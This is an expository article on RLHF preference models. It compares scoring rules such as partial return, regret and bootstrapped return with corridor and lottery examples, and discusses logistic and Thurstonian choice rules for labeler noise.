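# Telling apart psychological models of how people compare behaviors

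## What a model of comparison judgments has to specify

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer program by asking people which of two behaviors they prefer. A person, the labeler, watches two short recordings of behavior, called clips, and says which is better. The method uses many such answers to estimate what labelers want, then trains the program to do more of it. RLHF is useful when a goal is easy to recognize but hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback on clips one to two seconds long. Developers of language models use the same method, with written answers in place of clips.

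A single answer records only which of two clips the labeler chose. Inferring anything more from it requires an assumption about how the labeler made that choice.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car. In the first, the car drives at high speed toward a brick wall, and the recording stops before it gets there. In the second, a car that is about to hit the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. Knox and colleagues guess that most readers will prefer the second clip, which seems right. A labeler who judges the driving should prefer it, and so should one who imagines the next half-second. But a labeler who adds up what happened during the recording should prefer the first clip, because nothing bad happens in it. One who follows a simple rule such as "avoid the clip with a collision in it" would also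 choose the first. Any labeler might also press the wrong button. Labelers can therefore make the same choice for different reasons, and those reasons support different conclusions about what they want from a car.

### Reward, policy, value and advantage

The rival accounts share a vocabulary that a small example can introduce. A corridor has six cells in a row, with a goal in the rightmost cell. An agent (the program that acts) moves one cell left or right at each step, and moving left from the leftmost cell leaves it in place. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

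A reward function, r(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. In the corridor, the state is the agent's cell, and the reward is −1 for every step. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might always go right, or it might choose each action by tossing a coin.

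The state value, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward, which depends on how the agent will act. Three cells from the goal, an agent that always goes right needs three more steps, so the value is −3. An agent that tosses a coin needs 24 steps on average from the same cell, so the value is −24. Most of the models at issue use the value under the best possible policy, written V\*.

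The advantage measures a single action against the best one available. Let Q\*(s, a) be the reward to expect from taking action a once and acting optimally from then on. Then

Adv\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

Each step subtracts 1 from the total. From three cells away, a step right leaves two more steps, for a total of −3 and an advantage of 0. A step left leaves four more, for a total of −5 and an advantage of −2, because it adds one step on the way out and another on the way back. No action can be better than the best one, so this advantage is never above zero.

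In another example, two clips both start three cells from the goal and last two steps. The agent goes right twice in clip A and left twice in clip B. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, but the advantages add up to 0 in clip A and −4 in clip B. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use a grid-world pair with these totals and again suspect that readers will favor the clip with the better decisions.

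### A score and a choice rule

A model of comparison judgments has to specify a score and a choice rule. The score is a single number for each clip, meant to capture whatever the labeler responds to. The choice rule turns the two clips' scores into a probability of choosing each clip.

Partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip, is a score. So is the negative of regret, where regret is the total shortfall of the clip's decisions from optimal ones (4 for clip B, 0 for clip A). The most common choice rule starts from the assumption that the chance of choosing a clip is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two clips, that gives exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(score A) turns this into the logistic rule:

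P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A)).

If the score is based on regret, the probability for the corridor pair is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. If it is based on partial return, the two scores are equal, so the probability is 0.5. The scores affect the probability only through the gap between them, which is divided by another parameter, the temperature. When the temperature is near zero, the labeler almost always picks the higher-scoring clip, and when it is very high, the labeler is practically guessing. Many papers write the inverse of the temperature as β and call it the rationality coefficient.

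The logistic rule is one option among many. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the minimal conditions for a function that maps a gap in scores to a probability: a larger gap must make the better clip more likely to win, and swapping the two clips must swap their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues modified the logistic choice rule without changing the score. They assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however wide the gap is.

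Any score can be combined with any choice rule. The table gives the probability of choosing clip A under three scores and three choice rules, with the temperature set to 1 in both logistic rules.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Always pick the higher score | Logistic rule | Logistic rule with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Negative of regret | 0 | −4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
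| Negative of the distance to the goal in the last frame | −1 | −5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Four ideas about how people compare behaviors are often set against one another, though they concern two different parts of a model, the score and the choice rule. The ideas that people add up rewards and that people judge decisions are both claims about the score. The idea that people choose rationally but with noise is a claim about the choice rule, and it is compatible with either score. The fourth idea is that people use shortcuts, and a shortcut can replace either part. The last line of the table is a shortcut in the score, since the labeler ignores everything except where the agent ends up. A labeler who picks whichever clip played first, unless the other is obviously better, uses a shortcut in the choice rule.

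Evidence for regret is therefore not evidence against noisy rationality, and a dataset can support both. For the pair in the table, glancing at the last frame predicts the same answers as carefully assessing both decisions, so no number of repeats of this comparison could tell the two apart.

Recent work mostly keeps the choice rule fixed and varies the score. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study three models that "differ solely in the segment statistic", their term for the score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses partial return and regret as alternative utilities in one logistic formula, scaled by β. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret and also keeps the logistic rule. This approach isolates differences between scores but does not test the choice rule that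 the models share.

The choice rule is by far the older part. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone noticed that one person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and he used the proportion of answers each way to place the items on a psychological scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount the history of the logistic rule in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*: Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Christiano and colleagues applied it to clips in 2017, using each clip's summed reward as its score.

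### Log loss and fitting a reward function

Researchers usually use log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, to measure how well a model's probabilities match labelers' real answers. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip the labeler chose, averaged over all the answers. A model that gives 0.5 to everything scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whatever the labelers choose, so another model has to score below 0.69 to improve on it. When a labeler calls two clips equally good, each clip counts as half chosen, and no model can score below 0.69 on that answer.

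Log loss heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose 100 people compare the two corridor clips and 80 choose clip A. The regret score with the logistic rule at temperature 1 gave clip A a probability of 0.98. The log loss is then 0.02 for each of the 80 answers and 4.02 for each of the other 20, an average of 0.82. That is worse than a coin flip, even though the regret score ranks the clips the way most people do. The fault is in the choice rule, because raising the temperature to about 2.9 makes the model predict 80% and lowers the log loss to 0.50. A test that compares scores at an arbitrary fixed temperature could therefore reject the right one.

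Knox and colleagues allowed for this in their 2022 study by fitting a separate scaling factor for each model. On 1,812 judgments from 50 people, the log loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Very roughly, this means partial return gave the chosen clip a 54% probability each time, and regret gave it 57%. Both models used the logistic rule, so the result favors regret in combination with noisy rationality but does not show that the logistic rule best describes people's errors. Both models also leave much of human choice unexplained.

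Log loss can also be used to learn a reward function that nobody has written down. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, a neural network estimates a reward for every step. The system adds up the estimates within each clip, converts the two sums into a probability with the choice rule, and computes the log loss against the labeler's answer. It then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over all the recorded comparisons. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the current reward estimate and produces new clips for people to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as an old tool from economics, maximum likelihood estimation of a binary logit choice model, with clips as the alternatives. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sums rewards over steps, applies the logistic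 rule and minimizes log loss, and adds labels for the reasons behind each choice.

The same answers can yield an estimate of a parameter under one model and no information about it under another. In the example with 100 answers, let the penalty for each step be an unknown positive number c. Under regret, the gap between the two clips is 4c. The logistic rule at temperature 1 predicts 80% when 4c equals ln 4, so the best estimate of c is about 0.35. Under partial return, both clips have a penalty of 2c, so the gap is zero and the log loss is 0.69 for every c, and the answers give no information about c.

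(An estimate of 0.35 at temperature 1 makes the same predictions as a cost of 1 at temperature 2.9. Scaling the rewards and changing the temperature have the same effect, which is why many papers leave the temperature out.)

### Which reward function, and which model

The literature often conflates two unknowns, the labeler's reward function and how the labeler compares clips. Fitting a reward function estimates the first while assuming a model of the second. A low log loss shows that the reward function and the model together predict the labeler's answers, but it does not show that either is correct on its own.

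In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues examine the reward function and the model of comparison judgments separately. In the theoretical part, they assume that a given model produced the answers and ask whether unlimited data would reveal a reward function with the same optimal behavior as the true one. In the human part, they taught labelers the reward function by presenting the task as a delivery job with a dollar amount attached to each event, and they dropped people who did poorly on a comprehension test. Because the rewards were known, or at least taught, differences in log loss could count as evidence for or against a model. However, labelers may not have fully adopted the rewards they were taught. For example, a labeler who dislikes hitting a sheep by more than the stated 50 dollars has a somewhat different reward function from the one in the analysis.

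If neither a labeler's reward function nor their way of scoring clips is known, comparisons may not be enough to determine them. Suppose one labeler in the corridor has a reward function that gives −1 to every step, and judges clips by regret. A second labeler adds up rewards, but has a reward function that gives 0 to each step right and −2 to each step left, except for a move left from the leftmost cell, which gets −1 because the agent stays put and wastes only one step. The two give identical scores on every possible pair of clips, so no number of comparisons in that corridor will tell them apart. The central observation of the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues is that if people judge by regret and the method assumes partial return, the "reward function" it learns is actually an estimate of the advantage. If the goal moved to the left end, the first labeler would start to favor steps left,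 and the second would not.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about observed behavior in general. A policy cannot be split uniquely into a reward function and a way of planning for it, and a preference for simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Their theorem concerns actions rather than comparisons between clips, so it does not automatically apply here, but the difficulty is similar. They propose adding assumptions about people that cannot be learned from observation alone.

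A person may also not follow one fixed model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people use their reward function without changing the reward function itself. They showed labelers the relevant quantities, trained them to follow a particular model, or reworded the question. Each intervention had a significant effect for at least one of the models it targeted. So which model a labeler follows depends in part on what the researcher asks and how.

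## What people may be scoring: reward inside the clip, quality of decisions, or the expected future

The scores researchers have proposed differ mainly in how much a labeler considers beyond the clip. Under the narrowest score, the labeler counts only what happens in the clip. Under the others, the labeler also uses beliefs, which may be wrong, about how the agent could have acted or what will happen next.

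One pair of clips shows most of the differences. A corridor has eight cells, with the goal in the rightmost cell. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10 and ends the episode. The agent starts five steps from the goal. In clip A it moves two steps toward the goal. In clip B it moves two steps away, to the leftmost cell, and picks up a coin worth 1. The coin can be collected only once, and fetching it adds four steps, so it is not worth the trip. An agent that plays perfectly from a cell d steps from the goal will therefore collect a total of 10 − d. The starting cell is worth 5, the cell where clip A ends 7, and the cell where clip B ends 3.

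All the probabilities below come from the logistic rule at temperature 1.

### Reward inside the clip

The partial return of a clip with T steps is the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Clip A's two steps give it a partial return of −2. Clip B has the same step penalties but gains 1 for the coin, so its partial return is −1. A labeler who judges by partial return picks clip B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73.

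One argument for scoring a clip by the sum of its rewards is that reinforcement learning looks for behavior with a high sum. If labelers' answers depend on the same sum, the rewards that best explain those answers are the ones to train on. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward. An agent trained on such preferences ought to earn a high total. Fitting the reward function also takes little compute, because a clip's score is a plain sum and doesn't require working out optimal play for each candidate function.

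To judge clips by partial return, a labeler also needs only an opinion about what is on the screen, not knowledge of how to do the task well. That suits the contractors who supplied the data in 2017, who had read a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. The formula also leaves out discounting, which would make later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes people do not care when things happen within a clip, and that a discount would have been reasonable too. The choice should matter little for clips of one or two seconds.

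The main objection is that most people would surely pick clip A. Partial return ignores where a clip starts and ends, which is what matters in many tasks. Knox and colleagues point to chess, go and soccer, where the reward stays constant until the end of the game. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) makes the same point about a person whose only goal in chess is to win. Under partial return, that person would rate any two clips from the middle of a game equally, even if one ends with a lost queen. A version of the problem appeared in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, which used simulated labelers as well as human ones. The simulated labelers followed the true score exactly, so they called two clips equal when neither contained any reward, which was fairly common in some Atari games.

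In defense of partial return, Christiano and colleagues observe that such ties never made up a large majority of their data and still gave the system some information. Another reply is to show people longer clips. Knox and colleagues show that their score and partial return make identical predictions when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance, because there is no future reward left to estimate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories partly for this reason. It simulates its labelers, and it avoids partial return on short clips because the resulting labels would not match human judgments. However, one judgment of a long clip gives little information about which step led to it.

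A third defense of partial return is that the learned rewards can include whatever the labeler was anticipating. Marklund and Van Roy interpret the 2017 results as a case where the system assumed partial return but the rewards it learned for individual steps expressed expected future reward. This may explain why the method works, but it gives up partial return as an account of what labelers do, because the reward learned for a step no longer measures what happened in that step.

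### Quality of decisions

A clip's regret is the total shortfall of its actions from the best ones available:

regret = sum over steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

In clip A, both steps are the best possible, so the regret is 0. In clip B, the first step left loses 1 and leads to a cell worth 4, for a total of 3 where 5 was available, so the shortfall is 2. The second step loses 1, gains 1 from the coin and leads to a cell worth 3, for a total of 3 where 4 was available, so the shortfall is 1. Clip B therefore has a regret of 3, and a labeler who judges by regret picks clip A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95.

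When actions have certain results, the values of the cells in between cancel out and the sum shrinks to three terms:

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

For clip B this is 5 − (−1 + 3) = 3 again. Regret depends on the values of the first and last states as well as on partial return, which explains why people favor progress toward a goal even when every step carries the same penalty.

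Knox and colleagues, who proposed regret, favor it partly because a clip of perfect play always has zero regret and any clip with a mistake has more, however many coins it collects. They argue in their 2023 paper that regret can also account for people who care about outcomes, since the three-term version includes the rewards and the final state. Because regret and partial return agree on complete episodes with the same start, someone who believes in regret can accept that partial return sometimes works.

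Most recently, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* to argue that people judge behavior by simulating how things will turn out and by comparing what someone did with what they could have done. In one of their examples, decision A happened to turn out better than decision B, but people often prefer B because it would have gone well under any plausible circumstances, while A could easily have gone wrong. They also point out that automatic labelers for mathematical reasoning often grade an intermediate step by how frequently continuations from it reach the right answer. Such a grade is a forecast, so it is inaccurate to treat it as a reward for the step.

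Their looking-ahead example fits regret less well than they suggest. A person compares two unfinished clips, neither of which has earned any reward that would favor the better path. The person prefers the clip on the better path if they imagine a good continuation, but may prefer the other if they imagine a bad one. Regret measured against optimal play cannot change in this way, because it has one value for each clip, whatever continuation the labeler imagines. The example is better evidence for the scores in the next sections, which include the labeler's own forecast. The training gains that Kim and colleagues report for their method are compatible with regret, but they do not show how people made their judgments.

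The strongest assumption behind the regret model is that labelers can tell optimal from suboptimal behavior when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it will hold less well where labelers have less expertise. Telling the two apart is trivial in the corridor, but for a chess position it would take a grandmaster or a chess program. Marklund and Van Roy argue that one motivation for building AI systems is to get good decisions where people cannot make them, and that in those cases the labeler's idea of the best action will often be wrong.

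Knox and colleagues reply that much work on imitation learning, in which a system copies human demonstrations, makes a similar assumption, that the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so. A regret labeler also does not need exact values. Someone can see that a delivery van is driving in circles without knowing the shortest route, and small misjudgments would look like random error. This seems a fair answer for mistakes that go in all directions, but it does not help with a belief that is wrong in the same way every time.

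"Regret" here is a technical term for a shortfall, and it can be confused with two other uses of the word. In the regret theory of Loomes and Sugden (1982), a person choosing between gambles anticipates how it will feel to learn that the other gamble would have paid more. This regret is an emotion, and it depends on how the gambles turn out. A person who skips a lottery and then learns that their number won has reason for regret in Loomes and Sugden's sense, but if the ticket was a bad bet, the regret score for skipping it is zero. In research on online learning, as Kim and colleagues note, regret is the shortfall that a learner accumulates over many episodes.

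### Good decisions and good luck

Unlike the corridor, a lottery involves chance. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and wins 100 with probability 0.005, and there is nothing else to gain or lose. The average prize is 0.50, so buying loses 0.50 on average and the best policy is not to buy. In one clip the agent buys a ticket and wins, and in the other it walks past the counter.

The winning purchase has a partial return of 99, against 0 for walking past, so a labeler who adds up rewards is almost certain to choose it. The regret of buying is 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins, because V\* is 0 and the expected total from buying is −0.5. A regret labeler therefore prefers the clip without a ticket, but chooses it with a probability of only 0.62 because the mistake is small. Knox and colleagues mention lottery tickets as a case against partial return, which can score a poor decision highly because of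 a lucky result.

But a labeler might care about progress toward a goal, as regret implies, and still be impressed by a win. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this as a separate model, the change in expected return:

score = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start).

This score is the negative of the three-term formula for regret. Knox and colleagues used that formula for tasks without chance and said it would also suit people who judge observed outcomes in tasks with chance. In the corridor, the score agrees exactly with regret and is 0 for clip A and −3 for clip B. In the lottery, the winning purchase scores 99 + 0 − 0 = 99.

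The difference between the two scores is luck, in a precise sense. For each step, take the reward received plus the value of the state reached, and subtract what the action was worth on average, Q\*(s, a). Adding up these surprises gives

change in expected return = −regret + luck.

The winning ticket's return of 99 is the expected value of −0.5 plus 99.5 from luck. A losing ticket's return of −1 is the same expected value minus 0.5 from luck. The luck averages out to zero over many tickets, since 0.005 × 99.5 equals 0.995 × 0.5, but a labeler watches one ticket at a time.

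Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. There is a sheep at one exit, and hitting it gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip. If the vehicle enters the tunnel and comes out somewhere useful, a labeler who judges by the change in expected return prefers that clip, but one who judges by regret prefers the clip in which the vehicle made the better decision, even though it ended up worse off.

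Scoring clips by the change in expected return is appealing as a psychological model because the labeler doesn't have to work out everything that could have happened. The labeler still has to know what the first and last states are worth under optimal play. The weakness for training is that labelers who prefer clips in which a lottery ticket wins may teach an agent to buy lottery tickets. That makes such answers less useful, but it doesn't settle whether people give them. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes.

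Only tasks that involve chance can separate regret from the change in expected return. The human comparisons in the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues came from a task without chance, so they support both models equally. A direct test would have people compare two clips of the same ticket purchase, one where the ticket wins and one where it loses. Regret predicts a tie, while partial return and the change in expected return both predict that people will almost always choose the winning clip.

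### A labeler who is wrong about the world

The change in expected return uses V\*, the value under perfect play in the world as it is. Marklund and Van Roy replace it with whatever the labeler believes. Their score is the bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + V(end),

where V is the labeler's own estimate of the reward still to come. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a program often estimates a long-run total from a few observed rewards plus a guess about the rest. The estimate does not have to be accurate. It can even be zero everywhere, in which case the bootstrapped return is the same as partial return.

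For a labeler with accurate estimates, clip A scores −2 + 7 = 5 and clip B scores −1 + 3 = 2. The gap is 3, the same as under regret, because both clips start in the same cell and that cell's value cancels when their regrets are compared.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the effect of a mistaken belief with a robot that should reach a treasure in a grid quickly. In one clip, the robot takes a single step left, away from the treasure. In the other, it takes two steps toward it. A labeler who knows that the left edge is a dead end should prefer the second clip. But if the labeler thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, the step left looks like the start of a shortcut, and the labeler prefers the first clip.

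The same thing happens in the corridor if a labeler wrongly thinks that a step left from the leftmost cell leads straight to the goal. This labeler believes that clip B ends one step from the goal, in a cell worth 9, so clip B now scores −1 + 9 = 8. Clip A still scores 5, because going right remains the quicker way from where it ends. The labeler therefore chooses clip B with probability 0.95, while a well-informed labeler who wants the same things favors clip A.

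A labeler who judged by regret under the same false belief would also choose clip B, by the same margin. The two models therefore differ in what a learning system should infer from the choice. If a system assumes regret, models the corridor correctly as not wrapping around, and assumes the labeler understands this too, it can explain a preference for moving left only by inferring a reward at the left end, when the real cause is the labeler's false belief. A system that assumes bootstrapped return can instead give the leftmost cell a high estimated value and leave the reward function unchanged.

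To infer a labeler's goals, the system needs a way to tell rewards within a clip from the labeler's estimate of what happens after it. Comparisons between clips that end in the same state make this possible. The labeler's estimate is the same for both clips and cancels, so any preference must come from the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, the labeler's goals can be recovered whatever the labeler believes. They call this disentangling goals from beliefs. In chess, for example, a person may nearly always prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, and the system should conclude that the person wants to win and believes that taking queens helps.

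The extra freedom increases the amount of data needed. Marklund and Van Roy simulated labelers on a grid of 25 cells and left out pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. The system then needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Larger value estimates slowed learning further, while comparing only clips that ended in the same cell sped it up.

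Another objection is that the bootstrapped return ignores where a clip starts. Take a third clip, D, that starts one step from the goal and backs away for two steps. It ends in the same cell as clip A, three steps from the goal, and also has a partial return of −2. Both clips have a bootstrapped return of 5, so the model predicts that people will choose each with probability 0.5, even though the agent in clip A is approaching the goal and the agent in clip D has just given up a near-certain success. The regret of clip D is 4, and a regret labeler prefers clip A with probability 0.98. Comparisons between clips with different starting points are common in practice, since the clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people generally began in different states.

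Whether this counts against the model depends on what people notice. In 2022, Knox and colleagues considered a version with optimal values because they found it plausible that labelers tend to overlook the starting state. Marklund and Van Roy say that adding a term for the starting state would be easy and would make their model strictly more general. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses the version with optimal values, which still separates reward already received from reward anticipated but no longer allows for mistakes.

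Marklund and Van Roy also assume that a labeler's beliefs about how the world works stay fixed. But a person who believes in the wrap-around might see the agent bump into the left wall halfway through the session and drop that belief. The two researchers mention this kind of learning as a possible extension.

### A labeler with a particular agent in mind

A labeler who understands the world perfectly can still be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with two routes to its destination, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long one well away from it. The short route is better for a flawless driver but may be fatal for one who sometimes drifts, and the danger continues after the clip ends because the car is still next to the cliff. A labeler who judges by regret must prefer the short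 route regardless, because regret compares each action with optimal play and assumes optimal play afterwards.

Their belief-based model keeps the form of regret and changes the agent:

score = sum over steps of [Q^b(s, a) − V^b(s)],

where b is the policy that the labeler expects the agent to follow after training. Q^b and V^b are the counterparts of Q\* and V\* for an agent that follows b.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stand still, for the usual reward of −1 per step, and the labeler expects it to do so half the time and otherwise to move toward the goal. The agent then takes two steps on average to advance one cell, so a position d cells from the goal is worth 10 − 2d. The start is worth 0, the end of clip A is worth 4 and the end of clip B is worth −4. Clip A scores −2 + 4 − 0 = 2, and clip B scores −1 − 4 − 0 = −5. Clip A can score above zero because it is better than what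 the labeler expects from this agent. Moving away from the goal is a worse mistake when the agent will be slow to return, and the gap between the clips has grown from 3 to 7. The labeler now picks clip A with probability above 0.99.

Beliefs about the agent can also reverse a labeler's choice, as in the cliff example. Dandekar and colleagues give a minimal example. A safe action leads to a guaranteed reward of 0. A risky action leads to a state where the agent must choose again between an option that wins and one that loses. The risky action is better if the agent will choose well, but worse if it will pick the losing option more than half the time. The risk comes from the agent's second choice rather than from chance in the environment, so a labeler who sees only the first step has to guess how the agent will choose.

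The difficulty is that nobody knows which agent a labeler has in mind. Dandekar and colleagues suggest it could be the agent as it currently seems to behave, similar agents the labeler has met before, or the best that such an agent might achieve. The same person could judge the same pair differently depending on which of these they imagine. The model therefore makes precise predictions only when a researcher has told the labeler what to expect, as Dandekar and colleagues did in a study with people. They also work out which belief would be best for labelers to hold, but only as a theoretical reference point, and they do not propose computing it. With unlimited noiseless comparisons and an agent able to learn any policy, the best belief is that the agent will act optimally, and the model then reduces to regret.

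Kim and colleagues mix the two benchmarks. Their regret for a step is V\*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that produced the behavior, so they compare what this agent is expected to achieve with what a perfect one could. Even a clip of perfect moves can have positive regret if the agent is likely to make mistakes later. The formula also counts those later mistakes again at every step of the clip, and it is hard to imagine a person doing that.

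In *SP3O*, from August 2026, the score between partial return and regret takes this form for a clip of L steps, with discounting left out:

score = r₁ + … + r_(L−1) + Q^π(last state, last action) + error,

where π is the policy that the labeler is watching. The labeler adds up the rewards before the last step and then estimates how this agent will do from there. The argument for it is a modest view of what labelers know. They may have no idea what optimal play looks like, but they can watch an agent and extrapolate. Someone who sees a robot walking steadily toward a door can guess that it will arrive. The error term allows the guess to be off by a limited amount in either direction.

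If the agent shown nearly always heads for the goal and clip B records a rare lapse, the scores are about 5 for clip A and about 2 for clip B, much as with an accurate bootstrapped return. When actions have certain results, the *SP3O* score is a bootstrapped return in which the labeler's estimate is roughly right about this particular agent. The two differ when luck is involved. If the lottery clip ends with the purchase, the last step counts at its average value of −0.5, as it does under regret. If the recording runs for one more step while the agent leaves the shop, the 99 counts in full. A labeler's view of gambling seems unlikely to depend on when the recording stops, so this difference looks like a by-product of the mathematics.

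In *SP3O*, the labeler's forecast of what happens after a clip gets less weight as the clip gets longer. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in two of the paper's three robot tasks, the forecast after a 50-step clip has about 61% of its full weight. But a labeler who has seen only two short clips has little to base a forecast on, and the paper does not test whether people can make one. Its robot experiments use a simulated labeler and take the forecast from what actually happened next.

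### The scores side by side

The table shows every score for the corridor pair and for the choice between a winning ticket and no ticket. The lottery clips last one step. The belief-based row assumes the half-idle agent in the corridor and an agent that does not buy tickets in the lottery.

| Score | What the labeler must know or guess, besides what they want | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A | Winning ticket | No ticket | Chance of choosing the winning ticket |
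|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nothing outside the clip | −2 | −1 | 0.27 | 99 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Negative of regret | How the world works and how to act optimally in it | 0 | −3 | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Change in expected return | What the first and last states are worth under optimal play | 0 | −3 | 0.95 | 99 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Bootstrapped return, accurate beliefs | A guess at what the last state is worth | 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 99 | 0 | Almost 1 |
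| Bootstrapped return, labeler thinks the corridor wraps around | The same, and the guess is wrong | 5 | 8 | 0.05 | 99 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Belief-based | How the world works and how this agent will act after training | 2 | −5 | Above 0.99 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| *SP3O* | Roughly how well the agent on show will do from the last step on | About 5 | About 2 | About 0.95 | About −0.5 | About 0 | About 0.38 |

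## How scores become choices: random error or mental shortcuts

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews experiments in which the same person chose twice between the same two gambles. When the gambles were worth about the same on average, people switched roughly a quarter of the time. In one study, 53 people answered the same 100 questions in several sessions, and none gave identical answers in the first two.

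A choice rule has to allow for labelers' mistakes. One account is that the labeler has a stable score for each clip but makes random errors in applying it. The other is that the labeler never works out a full score and relies on a shortcut, which leads to mistakes on the same kinds of comparisons.

### Random error around a stable score

Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an option makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. In this account, called a random utility model, the impression of clip A is u_A + X_A, where u_A is its stable score and X_A is a random disturbance, and the impression of clip B is u_B + X_B. The person picks whichever clip makes the stronger impression at that moment. If clip A's score is higher by 1, the person usually picks clip A, but picks clip B whenever the disturbances favor it by more than 1.

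Thurstone tentatively assumed that the disturbances follow the normal distribution. The logistic rule comes from assuming the Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution, another bell-like curve, where P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ)). Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the standard result that the difference between two independent Gumbel disturbances has a logistic distribution with the same spread τ. The chance that clip A makes the stronger impression therefore follows the logistic rule, and the temperature is τ, the spread of a person's momentary impressions. When the scores differ by 1, the person picks the better clip 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, 73% at 1 and 56% at 4.

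Luce derived the same rule without assuming anything about impressions. His choice axiom is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only options should still do so when the menu also has milk. It follows that each option has a fixed positive weight v, and that the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options. Setting v = exp(score/temperature) gives the logistic rule for pairs and extends it to larger sets.

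Yellott (1977) compared the two theories in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. For pairs, normal and logistic errors give almost the same predictions, differing by no more than about one percentage point once the curves are scaled to match. Some disturbances other than Gumbel also give exactly the logistic rule for pairs, so comparisons between two clips reveal very little about the shape of the noise. Choices among three options are more informative, because only Gumbel disturbances then satisfy Luce's axiom.

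Yellott also gives a reason to expect Gumbel noise. Suppose a person may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the table instead had ten identical servings of each, the chance of taking coffee should presumably stay the same. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

### Why learning systems use a smooth error rule

A smooth rule is convenient because a small change in the estimated rewards always produces a small change in the log loss, so a system can improve its estimates step by step. If the rule were that labelers always pick the higher-scoring clip, a small change in an estimated reward would not affect the loss until it reversed the order of two clips.

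The frequency of a labeler's errors also reveals how much better one clip is than another. A labeler who never errs picks the better clip whether it is better by 0.1 or by 3, so the answers reveal only the order. A noisy labeler at temperature 1 picks it 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove a version of this in *Human irrationality*. When an observer watches a person act, noisy behavior can be arbitrarily more informative about the person's rewards than perfect behavior, but the observer has to know the temperature. In comparison data, the temperature and the scale of the rewards have the same effect, so errors alone reveal only the relative sizes of gaps.

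*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions two theoretical arguments for the logistic rule. First, the rule is the maximum entropy distribution that fits certain constraints from observed behavior, which means, roughly, that it adds the fewest further assumptions. Second, it describes a decision-maker who has to spend effort to find out which option is better. These arguments make the rule a sensible default, but they aren't evidence that people err in this way.

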